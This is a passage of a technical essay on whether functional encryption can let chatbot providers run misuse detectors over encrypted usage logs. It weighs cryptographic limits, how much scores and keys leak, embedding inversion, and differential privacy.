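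Yuan and colleagues split the work between two cloud companies that must not collude. They argue that each company would have too much to lose if its customers discovered collusion. That may be true of two competing cloud services, but an AI provider would have to find an independent company willing to run half of its misuse monitoring. Their system also hides the prediction from the cloud companies, whereas a misuse monitor must reveal it to the AI provider.

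### Products of two features

A weighted sum scores each feature separately, so it can't represent a case where a person's name and a question about breaking a lock are each harmless alone but worrying together. A quadratic function can, because it also gives a weight to each product of two features.

*Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme that computes such functions. The scheme takes two encrypted lists *x* and *y*, which can be the same list of features, and reveals *q*(*x*, *y*), the sum of *q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ over all pairs (*i*, *j*). The coefficients *q*ᵢⱼ define the detector.

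The main tool is a pairing, an operation *e* that takes an element from each of two groups and produces an element of a third. It satisfies *e*(*g*₁^*a*, *g*₂^*b*) = *g*ₜ^(*ab*), where *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*ₜ are fixed elements of the three groups. A pairing therefore multiplies two exponents without revealing either.

1. Setup. The authority picks two lists of random secrets, *s* and *t*, and publishes *g*₁^(*s*ᵢ) and *g*₂^(*t*ᵢ) for each feature.
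2. Key generation. The authority applies the detector to its own secrets and gives the provider *g*₂^*q*(*s*, *t*).
3. Encryption. The device picks a random number γ and a random two-by-two matrix *W*. It uses *W* to scramble each *x*ᵢ together with γ*s*ᵢ, and a matching inverse to scramble each *y*ⱼ together with −*t*ⱼ. It never learns the secrets, because it does all this in the exponent, starting from the published elements.
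4. Decryption. When the provider pairs the *i*-th element for *x* with the *j*-th element for *y*, the scrambling cancels and leaves the exponent *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − γ*s*ᵢ*t*ⱼ. Weighted and added up, these give *q*(*x*, *y*) − γ*q*(*s*, *t*). The functional key supplies the missing γ*q*(*s*, *t*), and a small discrete logarithm yields the result.

Ryffel and colleagues proved that the scheme passes the guessing game in the generic group model, which assumes that an attacker can only multiply and pair group elements and cannot exploit how a computer represents them. This is weaker evidence than a proof from a standard assumption such as decisional Diffie–Hellman, because a real attacker isn't restricted in this way.

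Pairings are slow, and a full quadratic function needs many of them. Ryffel and colleagues tested the scheme on images of 28 by 28 pixels, so *x* has 784 entries and a full quadratic function would need about 1.2 million pairings. They reduced this to 80. The provider first combines the 784 encrypted pixels into 40 weighted sums, which it can do without decrypting them. It then squares each sum and adds up the squares, with different weights for each output. This is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 40 neurons, each of which squares its input. Restricting the function to this form slightly reduces accuracy.

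Ryffel and colleagues trained the network on 60,000 synthetic images of the digits 0 to 9 in two fonts, with some distortion. It recognised the digit with over 97.7% accuracy. They rounded the pixels and weights to 4 bits to keep the final discrete logarithm small, and this rounding hardly affected the accuracy. *Reading in the Dark* (Dufour-Sans, Gay and Pointcheval, 2018) had reported 97.54% for a preliminary version on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

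The running times come from a computer with a 2.7 GHz Intel Core i7 processor. The second and third columns show how the steps would be divided in a chatbot service.

| Step | Who would run it | How often | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional key generation | Key authority | Once per detector | 0.094 seconds |
| Encryption | User's device | Once per conversation | 12.1 seconds |
| Evaluation | Provider | Once per conversation and detector | 2.97 seconds |
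| Discrete logarithms | Provider | Once per conversation and detector | 0.024 seconds |

Ryffel and colleagues took twelve seconds to encrypt an image smaller than most icons. That is slow, but they used a prototyping library, and better code on a newer processor would probably be much faster. The device has to encrypt each conversation only once, however many detectors the provider later applies. Encryption could run in the background after the user finishes chatting, so the delay seems tolerable on a laptop, though it would drain a phone's battery.

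### Why the encrypted part stops after one layer

Modern neural networks get most of their power from depth, with each layer working on the results of the layer before. A functional key can't evaluate a series of encrypted layers this way, because the result is decrypted when the provider applies the key. Anyone who encrypted that result again for a second layer would already have seen it. Ryffel and colleagues write that only single quadratic functions can be evaluated securely.

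Pairings impose the same limit, because a pairing multiplies two exponents and puts the product in the third group, where no further pairing can multiply it again. Boneh and colleagues ran into this limit in 2011 with a related type of scheme, and attributed it to the fact that bilinear maps, the general name for pairings, take only two inputs.

If the user's device computed every product of two pixels and encrypted those instead of the pixels, a quadratic key could compute functions that multiply four pixels together, but this adds only one more layer of squaring. An image of 784 pixels has more than 300,000 such products, and encrypting them all would take over an hour at the speed Ryffel and colleagues measured.

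Ryffel and colleagues therefore run the first part of the network on encrypted data and add layers that run on its decrypted output. The extra layers improve accuracy, but the provider sees that output, which can reveal more than the digit. A second network given only that output could learn to identify the digit's font.

The final decision also happens in the clear. To name the digit, the network must find the largest of its ten outputs, and to flag a conversation, a detector must check whether the score exceeds a threshold. Both are comparisons, whose results jump from one answer to another, and a quadratic function can't do this because it changes smoothly. A provider that uses either kind of scheme therefore receives the score of 13 and compares it with the threshold itself, so it learns how close each unflagged conversation came to being flagged.

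### Keys that look for an exact match

Some older schemes, which Boneh and colleagues classify as predicate encryption, return a plain yes or no, but only to narrow questions. The device encrypts a message together with a hidden label, and a key decrypts the message only if the label meets the key's condition. Otherwise, the key holder learns nothing new about the message.

In hidden vector encryption, which Boneh and Waters proposed in 2007, the label is a list of fields, and the key specifies values for some of them and ignores the others. A key could open every conversation whose label contains a certain file fingerprint. In 2008, Katz, Sahai and Waters proposed a more general scheme that tests whether a weighted sum of hidden numbers is exactly zero. This scheme can also check a hidden number *z* against a short blocklist. To test whether *z* is 5, 8 or 9, the key can check whether (*z*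 − 5)(*z* − 8)(*z* − 9) equals zero. The device encrypts 1, *z*, *z*² and *z*³, and the key contains the coefficients of the multiplied-out expression.

These keys suit the parts of misuse monitoring that already rely on exact comparison, such as hash matching and blocklists. They are little use against someone who rephrases a request, because changing one word changes the fingerprint. Abdalla and colleagues rejected the zero test because they needed the actual value of the sum.

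### A short list of detectors that the user's device runs

The brute-force construction of Boneh and colleagues has none of these mathematical limits, because the user's device runs every detector and encrypts each result under a separate key. Detectors can be arbitrarily complex. One could be a language model with a threshold at the end, which would give the provider a flag and no score. An encrypted flag takes perhaps 100 bytes, compared with 32 kilobytes for the encrypted embedding above. Boneh and colleagues proved that the construction passes the guessing game if the underlying encryption is secure. They also gave a version with simulation security, which uses a random oracle *H*. In that version, the device encrypts a random string instead of the result, and stores the result separately, masked with the value of *H* on that string.

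The proof that the construction is safe requires the length of each result to be public already, because the ciphertext reveals it. If a detector returned the whole conversation when it found misuse and a single 0 when it did not, anyone could tell the verdict from the size of the ciphertext, without a key. To prevent this, the device would have to pad all results to the same length.

The larger problem is still that dishonest users can study detectors that run on their own devices. They can even more easily change the software to skip the detectors and encrypt 0 each time. The provider would decrypt a valid 0 and have no reason to suspect anything. The schemes for weighted sums and products have the same weakness, since a device can encrypt false features, but they keep the detector's weights on the provider's side.

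The devices would also have to be powerful enough to run the models. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes even if each weight is stored in only 4 bits. A good laptop can run one such model, but five would be too much for most phones.

So the brute-force construction would work today for five or ten small detectors, provided users do not tamper with their software. That might be enough for a company monitoring its own employees' computers. It is much less useful to a public chatbot service, whose worst users have a strong incentive to tamper.

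### Arbitrary detectors and program obfuscation

A provider needs to be able to get a key for any program and use that key on a ciphertext that the user's device made without knowing the program. Boneh and colleagues called this the grand challenge of the field in 2011. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate scheme in 2013, using program obfuscation.

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. Ideally, the rewritten program would reveal nothing except its answers, but Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It ensures that if two programs have the same size and give the same answer to every input, nobody can tell which one was obfuscated. As *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts,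 Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind still hides as much as any efficient obfuscator could.

In Garg and colleagues' scheme, the user's device encrypts the conversation twice, under different public keys, and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same text. The functional key is an obfuscated program that checks the proof, decrypts the first ciphertext with a private key hidden in the program, runs the detector on the text and outputs the verdict. The provider can run the program any number of times but can't extract the private key.

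The second ciphertext is there for the security proof. A program that decrypts the first copy and a program that decrypts the second always give the same verdict, so the obfuscator hides which one the provider holds. The proof can therefore switch between the two programs, each time changing the copy that the current program does not decrypt.

The detector in such a key could be a language model of any depth with a threshold applied to its output. Conversely, cryptographers can build an obfuscator from a sufficiently efficient general functional encryption scheme. Ryffel and colleagues call the two problems essentially equivalent. So nobody is likely to make functional encryption practical for arbitrary programs without also making obfuscation practical.

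Gorbunov and colleagues' scheme, which limits the number of keys in advance, does not need obfuscation. However, its ciphertexts grow with the size of the detector because each one contains a scrambled copy of the computation. A language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token it reads. At about 100 logical operations per multiplication and 32 bytes per operation, the ciphertext would need about 25 terabytes for every token in the conversation. This estimate is rough, but storing a log this way would be feasible only if the estimate were too high by a factor of many millions.

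Ryffel and colleagues considered a messaging app that would encrypt all messages end to end and still filter out illegal content, abusive speech or explicit images, a use very close to misuse monitoring. In 2019 they judged that this was not feasible within a reasonable computing time, because other researchers had broken concrete proposals for obfuscation and the remaining ones were far too slow.

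The first reason is now much weaker. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai announced a construction, published in 2021, that rests on assumptions most cryptographers find believable. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called it an amazing theoretical result but "not even remotely close to being practical", since simple calculations would take days. The construction also doesn't resist quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that all current candidates built on lattices, the usual basis for resisting quantum computers, need new and non-standard assumptions, many of which others have already broken.

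The second reason still holds. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* cites an estimate that early obfuscators produced programs whose size grew as the 10.92th power of the original's. Later work reduced the exponent to five, but a formula with 1,000 operations still becomes an obfuscated program of about 10¹⁵ units. Jain, Lin and Sahai proved that the growth is polynomial for all programs, which counts as efficient in theory but still permits enormous sizes.

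There is some recent practical work on obfuscation, much of it by Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of 16 answers could replace it. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, aims at programs with at least 64 input bits and describes this as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table. Sixty-four bits hold eight characters of text, while the 500-character prompt from the discussion of selective security has about 4,000 bits.

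The team's main paper, *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), turns a functional encryption scheme into an obfuscator. By the team's own estimates, its conversion method is at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than earlier ones. The conversion now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time, and nearly all the rest is spent on decryption in the functional encryption scheme itself. If the conversion took a billionth of a second, the whole evaluation would last at least 10²⁴ seconds, more than a million times the age of the universe. The scheme has a special structure designed for obfuscation, so a general scheme designed only for monitoring might need less computation. But the abstract, last revised in June 2026, still describes obfuscation as far from practical.

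Long inputs are another problem. Jain and Jin point out in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that in all known general obfuscation constructions, the security proof loses a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the program's input. This loss is negligible for a 4-bit input, but for a 4,000-bit prompt the factor is around 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, and a designer would have to make the underlying keys far longer to compensate. A functional encryption scheme that doesn't use obfuscation can avoid this loss, but speed would still be a problem.

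Ryffel and colleagues' judgment therefore still holds for any content filter that resembles a modern classifier. It was perhaps too pessimistic about very simple filters, since their own scheme can compute a quadratic score.

### The size of a language-model classifier

Providers rarely publish the sizes of the misuse classifiers they run, but several companies have released classifiers that anyone can download. The standard version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 (2024) has 8 billion weights. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) comes in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) in versions with about 20 and 120 billion. The encrypted part of Ryffel and colleagues' digit classifier has around 32,000 weights, so Llama Guard 3 is about 250,000 times as large.

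Faster computers could eventually make up for a difference in size, but not in depth, because the schemes cannot compute deeper functions at any speed. Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers, and each has a step called attention that multiplies together three quantities that all depend on the text. Counting only these multiplications, the final score would involve products of 3³² numbers, almost 2 quadrillion, while the quadratic scheme allows products of only two. Reasoning models, the most capable detectors, are even further out of reach because they write out their thoughts before deciding, and each token they write requires another pass through all the layers.

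The user's device could instead run the language model, and the provider would use the functional key only to score the encrypted embedding. Small embedding models have tens of millions of weights and run easily on a phone. Some produce lists of 384 numbers, about half as many as the pixels in the digit images, so the device might encrypt a list in around 6 seconds with Ryffel and colleagues' software. The embedding model can be public because it isn't trained to detect misuse. The provider keeps the weights that distinguish conversations about malware from those about cooking. It can retrain them and request a new key from the authority without changing anything on users' devices.

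A weighted sum of a conversation's embedding would probably be good at recognising subjects but bad at judging intentions. A thriller writer's question about poison and a poisoner's question have similar embeddings, so they would tend to get similar scores. An embedding also reduces a long conversation to a few hundred numbers, which can obscure one dangerous request among fifty harmless ones. And gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a new rule as soon as it is added to the model's instructions, whereas a weighted sum has to be retrained on new examples.

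A quadratic detector would be expensive for the provider, but not prohibitively so. At 2.97 seconds per evaluation, a service with a billion conversations a day would need about 34,000 computers like the one Ryffel and colleagues used, running continuously, for a single detector. Better software should reduce that number considerably. A weighted sum needs no pairings and would cost far less, so a provider that wanted to start now would probably begin with that kind of detector.

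## How much the permitted result reveals

Even a flawless functional encryption scheme gives the key holder the output of each permitted function, and both security definitions allow the key holder to infer whatever it can from those outputs. The privacy of a usage log therefore depends on which functions the key authority permits, and how many.

In the earlier example, a user's device encrypted the list (3, 1, 2), which stood for 3 mentions of avoiding antivirus software, 1 of a university course and 2 named companies. A detector with weights (2, −1, 4) returned 13. Suppose the authority also issues a key with weights (1, 0, 1), which returns 5, and a key with weights (0, 1, 0), which returns 1. The provider calls the unknown counts *a*, *b* and *c* and writes down what it knows:

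- 2*a* − *b* + 4*c* = 13
- *a* + *c* = 5
- *b* = 1

With *b* = 1, the top line becomes 2*a* + 4*c* = 14. Doubling the middle line gives 2*a* + 2*c* = 10, and subtracting this from the top line leaves 2*c* = 4. So *c* = 2 and *a* = 3, and the provider has recovered the whole message without attacking the encryption.

Abdalla and colleagues anticipated this objection when they published their scheme for weighted sums. They answer that the problem lies in the function and would affect any scheme that computes it. A scheme for arbitrary programs would likewise reveal the whole message to someone with a set of keys that each returned a different bit of it. In their view, asking a scheme to stay secure against such a person is like asking it to stay secure against someone with the master secret key.

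Someone with *n* keys can generally recover all *n* features of a message, as long as no key's weights are a linear combination of the others'. If each message is embedded as 384 numbers, a provider that retrained 20 detectors weekly would collect the 384 keys needed in under 20 weeks, and all of them would work on every conversation in the log.

Because the results are exact, retraining the detector can reveal private information even if the weights change only slightly. If the weights change from (2, −1, 4) to (2, −1, 5), the score rises from 13 to 15, and the difference, 2, is the number of companies the user named.

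The provider can also learn a lot from fewer keys than features. If it has only the results 13 and 5, and knows that counts are never negative, it can narrow the counts to four possible lists: (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 3), (1, 5, 4) and (0, 7, 5). Even one key can reveal all three counts if somebody chooses its weights for that purpose. For example, weights of (10,000, 100, 1) would return 30,102, which shows that the counts are 3, 1 and 2.

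### Minimal and operational leakage

*Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen* (Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms minimal leakage and operational leakage. Minimal leakage is what the final answer alone reveals, while operational leakage is what a real implementation reveals, including any intermediate values that the key holder sees unencrypted. If a misuse detector only needs to output "flagged" or "not flagged", that output is the minimal leakage. Practical schemes return a score, or several scores that a further program combines, so their operational leakage is usually larger.

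Carpov and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants to run a neural network on patients' encrypted records. A health authority holds the master secret key and must decide whether the network is acceptable. The paper is intended partly to help such an authority decide.

A result that is *n* bits long can reveal at most *n* bits about the message. A one-bit flag therefore can't reveal the full text of a 500-character prompt that could have been almost anything. But if the key holder could already narrow the message down to a few possibilities, even a short result may be enough to identify it. One bit is also enough to settle a yes-or-no question about a person.

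There is no general way to calculate exactly how much a function leaks, so Carpov and colleagues estimated it by training neural networks to recover hidden information from the results. This gives a lower bound, because a better attacker might recover more. Their attacker follows the protocol, knows the whole classifier and has similar data to train on. A chatbot provider would fit this description.

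They began with MNIST's handwritten digits. In each classifier, one to ten functional keys produced weighted sums or quadratic scores from the 784 pixels, and a second network identified the digit from those unencrypted scores. They did not run any encryption because they were studying only the output. One attacking network had to reconstruct the original image from the predicted digit alone, while another also received the scores.

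The attacker who knew only the digit could do no better than draw the average 3 or the average 7. With ten scores, the attacker produced images in which the writer's strokes and style were easy to recognise. With one score, the attacker learned about as much as from the digit alone, but the classifier was also poor. It was right about half the time with a weighted sum and a little over 70% of the time with a quadratic score. With five scores, some digits were easier to recover than others, and the attacker without the scores made errors 1.11 to 1.5 times as large as the attacker with them, depending on the digit.

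The number of keys affected the leakage more than the type of function did. Quadratic keys leaked about as much as the same number of keys for weighted sums, so a provider that adopted the quadratic scheme would get a better classifier but not much more privacy. Using fewer keys would improve privacy more. The design in *Reading in the Dark* uses ten quadratic keys, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest score. Carpov and colleagues had a second network interpret the scores and reached about the same accuracy with five keys, which also halves the number of decryptions.

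A digit is far more predictable than a conversation, so ten numbers describe much more of it. The other data set, Census Income, is closer to what a usage log might reveal. It contains records of about 50,000 people, including age, education, sex and race, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker tried to infer sex and race from the classifier's output. Carpov and colleagues measured the attacker's success on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

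With one key, the attacker always did better when given the score than when given the yes-or-no answer. With six to ten keys, the attacker could infer with very high confidence that a given person was male, which the paper calls a real risk to privacy. But the number of keys made little difference to how well the classifier predicted income, so a provider with a similar task could drop most of the keys with little loss of accuracy. The results for race are less certain because some groups were very small, with only 0.83% of people in the category "other".

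Predictions of sex and race from the yes-or-no answer alone were also more accurate than guessing. Carpov and colleagues attribute this to an uneven data set in which income is correlated with the other features. No encryption scheme can remove this leakage, because it would remain even if the key revealed only the answer.

### Learning the font from the digit scores

An attacker can learn something private from a message without reconstructing it. Ryffel and colleagues give the example of a spam filter whose output also lets the mail company work out whether the recipient is interested in technology or culture. They call this collateral learning, and tested it on the same images of digits in two fonts that they had used for their quadratic scheme.

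The permitted task was to name the digit, and the private feature was the font. For each image, the provider received ten scores, one per digit. Nobody had designed these scores to carry information about fonts, but Ryffel and colleagues trained a second network to guess the font from them. After fewer than ten passes through the training data, it was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When all the images showed the same digit, so that only the font and the distortion varied, its accuracy was 96.9%.

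Ryffel and colleagues first tried to reveal less by reducing the number of outputs that the encrypted part of the network passed to the unencrypted layers. The attacker's accuracy began to fall noticeably with fewer than seven outputs, and averaged 76.4% with four. With three outputs, the main network still identified 97.1% of the digits correctly, about two percentage points below its best.

They then trained the encrypted part to produce outputs that would help the main network identify the digit but would not help a simulated attacker identify the font. After this adversarial training, they gave the attacker another 50 passes through the data to recover. They also tried ten other kinds of attacking model, whose accuracy at telling the fonts apart ranged from 52.5% to 58.9%. The main network was still more than 97.7% accurate. The best attackers were methods such as random forests, which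 work quite differently from the neural network simulated in training. This suggests that the protection partly depends on predicting what kind of model an attacker will use.

A bigger difficulty, which Ryffel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the trainer must name the private feature in advance. Their set of digits had one such feature, the font. A conversation can reveal many, including the user's health, religion, sexuality, employer, debts and plans to leave a spouse. A provider would also need examples labelled with each feature to train against it, so it would have to collect the kind of information it had promised not to learn.

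The two groups disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Carpov and colleagues say their reconstruction method would still work quite efficiently on the adversarially trained system, because that system reveals so many results. Ryffel and colleagues reply, in effect, that many attackers want one particular fact rather than the whole input. Both kinds of attack matter for a usage log, since a curious employee may want to know only whether a certain user is pregnant, while an intruder might be happy to have any readable text.

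The font experiment was also unusually favourable to the defence, because the font had nothing to do with the digit. In the census data, income and sex were correlated, so the permitted answer itself revealed information about the private feature. Adversarial training can remove what the scores reveal beyond the answer, but removing what the answer itself reveals would make the answer less accurate.

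### Neural networks trained on encrypted data

Some systems use functional encryption to train a neural network on data that the company running the server is not supposed to see. *Functional Encryption in Secure Neural Network Training* (Ioniță and Ioniță, 2025) examines two of them, CryptoNN and FENet. In both, the server uses functional keys to compute the weighted sums that enter the network's first hidden layer, then does the remaining computation on unencrypted values. Because the server also knows the weights, it is in the same position as the provider with three equations, but with one equation for each neuron in that layer.

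If the layer has at least as many neurons as the input has numbers, the server can generally recover the input completely. Ioniță and Ioniță did this with images fed to two well-known image networks. For one of them, 3 of the 16 channels in the first layer were enough. With smaller layers, they recovered part of the image. A 1,024-pixel greyscale picture of a frog was blurred but recognisable from 500 neurons, and accurate from about 1,000. Recovering each image took less than half a second on an ordinary computer.

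CryptoNN argued that an honest but curious server could learn nothing unless it collected a representative set of readable data. Ioniță and Ioniță's attack needs no such data and works on one image at a time. It also works when a trained network classifies new inputs, so it is relevant to a misuse detector. FENet can use a form of functional encryption that hides the weights in a key from the key's holder, but this doesn't help when the server already knows the weights.

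One of their improvements relies on neighbouring pixels having similar colours, and they say it can't be used on text. But complete recovery doesn't depend on this improvement. If a detector applied 400 neurons to an encrypted embedding of 384 numbers, the authority would have issued 400 keys for what looked like a single classifier, and the provider would probably have the embedding the first time it ran the detector.

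The proposed remedies keep the first layer's weights on the client's side. In one version, the client encrypts the weights as well as the data, using slow pairings. In the other, the client computes the first layer without encryption and sends the server the results. Either way, the client has to update the weights throughout training. Ioniță and Ioniță argue that the server then has more unknowns than equations, which is plausible but doesn't prove that it learns nothing useful. In misuse monitoring, the client is the user's device, so these remedies would also give part of the detector to the people it is supposed to catch.

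### From an embedding back to the words

A provider that recovers an embedding gets a few hundred numbers rather than a readable conversation. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that such numbers can be turned back into text, at least when the text is short. For some years many engineers had assumed this was impossible, and companies stored embeddings in place of documents partly for that reason.

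The method, Vec2Text, works by repeated correction. A language model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the target embedding, and has a second model revise the guess to bring its embedding closer to the target. The attacker must be able to run the embedding model but doesn't need to see its weights. In the scheme discussed earlier, users' devices compute the embeddings, so the embedding model would be public and an attacker could run it.

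Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages (around 25 words) exactly, using 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidate texts in each round. In a test on clinical notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names, they recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but got 89% of the full names right. An attacker can therefore learn the most sensitive part of a text without recovering the whole text exactly.

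In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the main experiments with the published models and mostly got the same results. They found that the attack works best on texts about as long as those it was trained on. It also recovered 36% of the easy leaked passwords they tested and 4% of the hard ones, even though passwords have no clear meaning for an embedding to capture.

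In the latest results, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested the same kind of attack on short prompts, which are closer to those in a usage log. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* describes training the attack on newer commercial embedding models and testing it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. The attack recovered nearly half of the health-related prompts from one OpenAI model's embeddings, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

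| Study | Text | Embedding model | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, 32 tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 81 tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% |
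| Elaasar and Lopes | General prompts, 60–80 characters | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | GTR-base | 14.8% |

Elaasar and Lopes point out that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may partly explain the high figure for health. They trained each attack only once and did not measure how often it recovered names or numbers. Their figures are also for one method with few corrections, so a more patient attacker would probably do better.

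Long conversations are much safer from this attack. Exact recovery falls from 60.9% to 8.0% when the passages grow from 32 to about 81 tokens, and a conversation with a chatbot can run to thousands. But even at 81 tokens, the recovered text still shared most of its words with the original. The limit may also come more from current methods than from the embeddings. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so 384 numbers of eight bits each could in principle hold about 3,000 characters. Embedding models may not keep that much detail, however, because they are trained to capture meaning.

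All these attacks start from the complete embedding, which functional encryption withholds until the provider has enough keys. None of the three studies tried to recover text from a few weighted sums. But a provider with a few scores could identify a short, common prompt much more simply, by computing the embedding and scores of a million likely prompts and looking for matches. If the scores are spread over about 50,000 values, around 20 prompts on the list will share any given score. A second detector's score would usually leave only one. This method would work for "how do I know if I'm pregnant" but not for a long exchange that nobody could have guessed. If the provider received only a flag that half the prompts on the list would trigger, it would still have 500,000 candidates, and it would need about 20 such flags in total to narrow the list to around one prompt.

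### What one flag discloses

If the cryptography revealed only the flag, operational leakage would equal minimal leakage, the best any encryption can do. The flag itself could still reveal something important about the user, depending on what the detector looks for.

From a flag for malware, the provider learns that someone may be writing malware. A flag for suicidal thoughts, extremist sympathies or sexual interest in children reveals something that could lead a person to lose their job or family. The provider knows whose flag it is because the account details are stored with the ciphertext. An employer, a court or an intruder who obtained a list of flagged accounts could harm the people on it without reading their conversations.

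The one-bit limit applies to the average result, so it can understate how much a flag reveals. Suppose a detector flags one conversation in 10,000. Almost all conversations return the expected 0, so the average result reveals only about 0.0015 bits. But a 1 reveals about 13 bits, enough to pick out one person from 10,000. Nearly all the leakage is therefore about the few people who are flagged.

Many of those people will have done nothing wrong. If one user in 10,000 is planning violence, a million users will include 100 planners. A detector that flags 90% of planners and 1% of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 other people, so more than 99% of its flags would be false. Someone who understands this will treat a flag as weak evidence, but someone who finds only a list of names might not. Because the text stays encrypted, the people wrongly flagged can't easily be cleared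 unless they agree to show their conversations.

Flags also reveal more as they accumulate. One verdict on one conversation is a single bit, but if a person has one conversation with an AI every day for a year and 20 detectors check each one, the result is 7,300 dated verdicts. A run of self-harm flags that starts in March and stops in June suggests that the person was struggling during those months. None of the experiments above covers this, since they looked at one image or one census record at a time.

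### The price of revealing less

The device can make the embedding less informative before encrypting it. Morris and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to each number in the embedding. At the right level, this cut the quality of the recovered text to 13% of its original value, while a search engine using the noisy embeddings lost only 2% of its performance. More noise damaged the search too.

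Seputis and Langerak found that rounding each number to eight bits also weakens the attack. On a collection of debate arguments, the attack's score on a standard measure of overlap with the original text, where 100 is perfect, fell from 59.1 to 19.0, and search results were as good as before. On short questions from the website Quora, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. Functional encryption would provide this protection automatically, because the practical schemes already require small whole numbers.

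These figures may overstate how well noise and rounding would work for misuse detection. Both teams used attacks trained on clean embeddings, and an attacker who trained on noisy or rounded ones would probably recover more. Both also measured the loss in search quality rather than in detection accuracy. A misuse detector has to distinguish a thriller writer's question about poison from a poisoner's, and may depend on the fine detail that noise and rounding remove.

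The noise can instead go into the functional key. *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis, 2025) describes a scheme for weighted sums in which the key returns *f*(*x*) plus a random number that the key holder cannot learn. With enough noise, the result satisfies differential privacy. The scheme runs in milliseconds, while comparable ones take seconds or longer, and the paper uses it to train a simple statistical model on encrypted records.

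This scheme was designed for medical studies that combine many people's data, and it would fit a usage log badly. Each person can encrypt only one record under a given label, such as the name of a study, so a chatbot user would need a new label for every conversation. The authority must also track how much privacy each person has lost. Every query uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the authority has to refuse further queries. A provider would therefore eventually have to stop monitoring a user.

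Noise also conflicts with the purpose of a flag. Differential privacy has a parameter ε, and smaller values give more protection. If it is to protect a single conversation, no result may be more than *e*^ε times as likely for one conversation as for any other. This applies to "not flagged" as much as to "flagged". A detector that flags 90% of real attacks must then flag at least 0.9/*e*^ε of harmless conversations. It leaves 10% of attacks unflagged, so it may leave at most 0.1·*e*^ε of harmless conversations unflagged. At ε = 1, that allows only 27% of them to go unflagged, and the detector must flag the other 73%:

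| ε | Least share of harmless conversations flagged | Out of a billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 730 million |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6 million |
| 10 | 0.004% | 41,000 |

At ε = 10, the number of false flags might be tolerable, but a flag could be 22,000 times as likely for one conversation as for another, which is hardly any protection. Losses from separate detectors also add up, so twenty detectors with ε = 1 each use as much of the privacy budget as one detector with ε = 20.

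The authority could also limit which keys work on which conversations. *Inner-Product Functional Encryption with Fine-Grained Access Control* (Abdalla, Catalano and colleagues, 2020) presents schemes for weighted sums in which each ciphertext carries an access policy, and a key returns a result only if its attributes satisfy that policy. For instance, a fraud detector's key might work only on conversations from a payments product. Keys that don't match reveal nothing, so they add no equations. Wrapping an ordinary weighted-sum ciphertext in a separate layer of access-controlled encryption would not achieve this, because once one key opened the outer layer, the provider could use all its other keys on the ciphertext inside.

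Access policies help most when different people hold different keys and need different records, as in a hospital. A chatbot provider holds all the keys and wants to run most of its detectors on most conversations, so a policy strict enough to protect users would leave many conversations unchecked for some kinds of misuse. A cap on the number of keys per conversation would also limit detection. With a cap of 50 on an embedding of 384 numbers, the provider could never solve for the whole embedding by algebra alone, but 20 detectors would use up the cap by the second round of retraining. The provider could then run improved detectors only on new conversations, so an attack that investigators recognised late would go undetected in the old log.

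## Who issues the keys and who checks the detector

A cap on the number of keys protects users only if someone other than the provider enforces it. The key authority can enforce it because it alone holds the master secret key, but holding that key also makes it the most powerful party in the system. In the weighted-sum example, the authority's secrets were (4, 6, 5). The key for the weights (1, 0, 0) is the first secret, 4, and it reveals the first count in any user's encrypted list. The master secret key therefore contains a key to each individual feature. For an embedding of 384 numbers, it would take up about 12 kilobytes, and anyone who had it could recover every embedding in the log. In a scheme for arbitrary programs, its holder could issue a key that reveals the full text.

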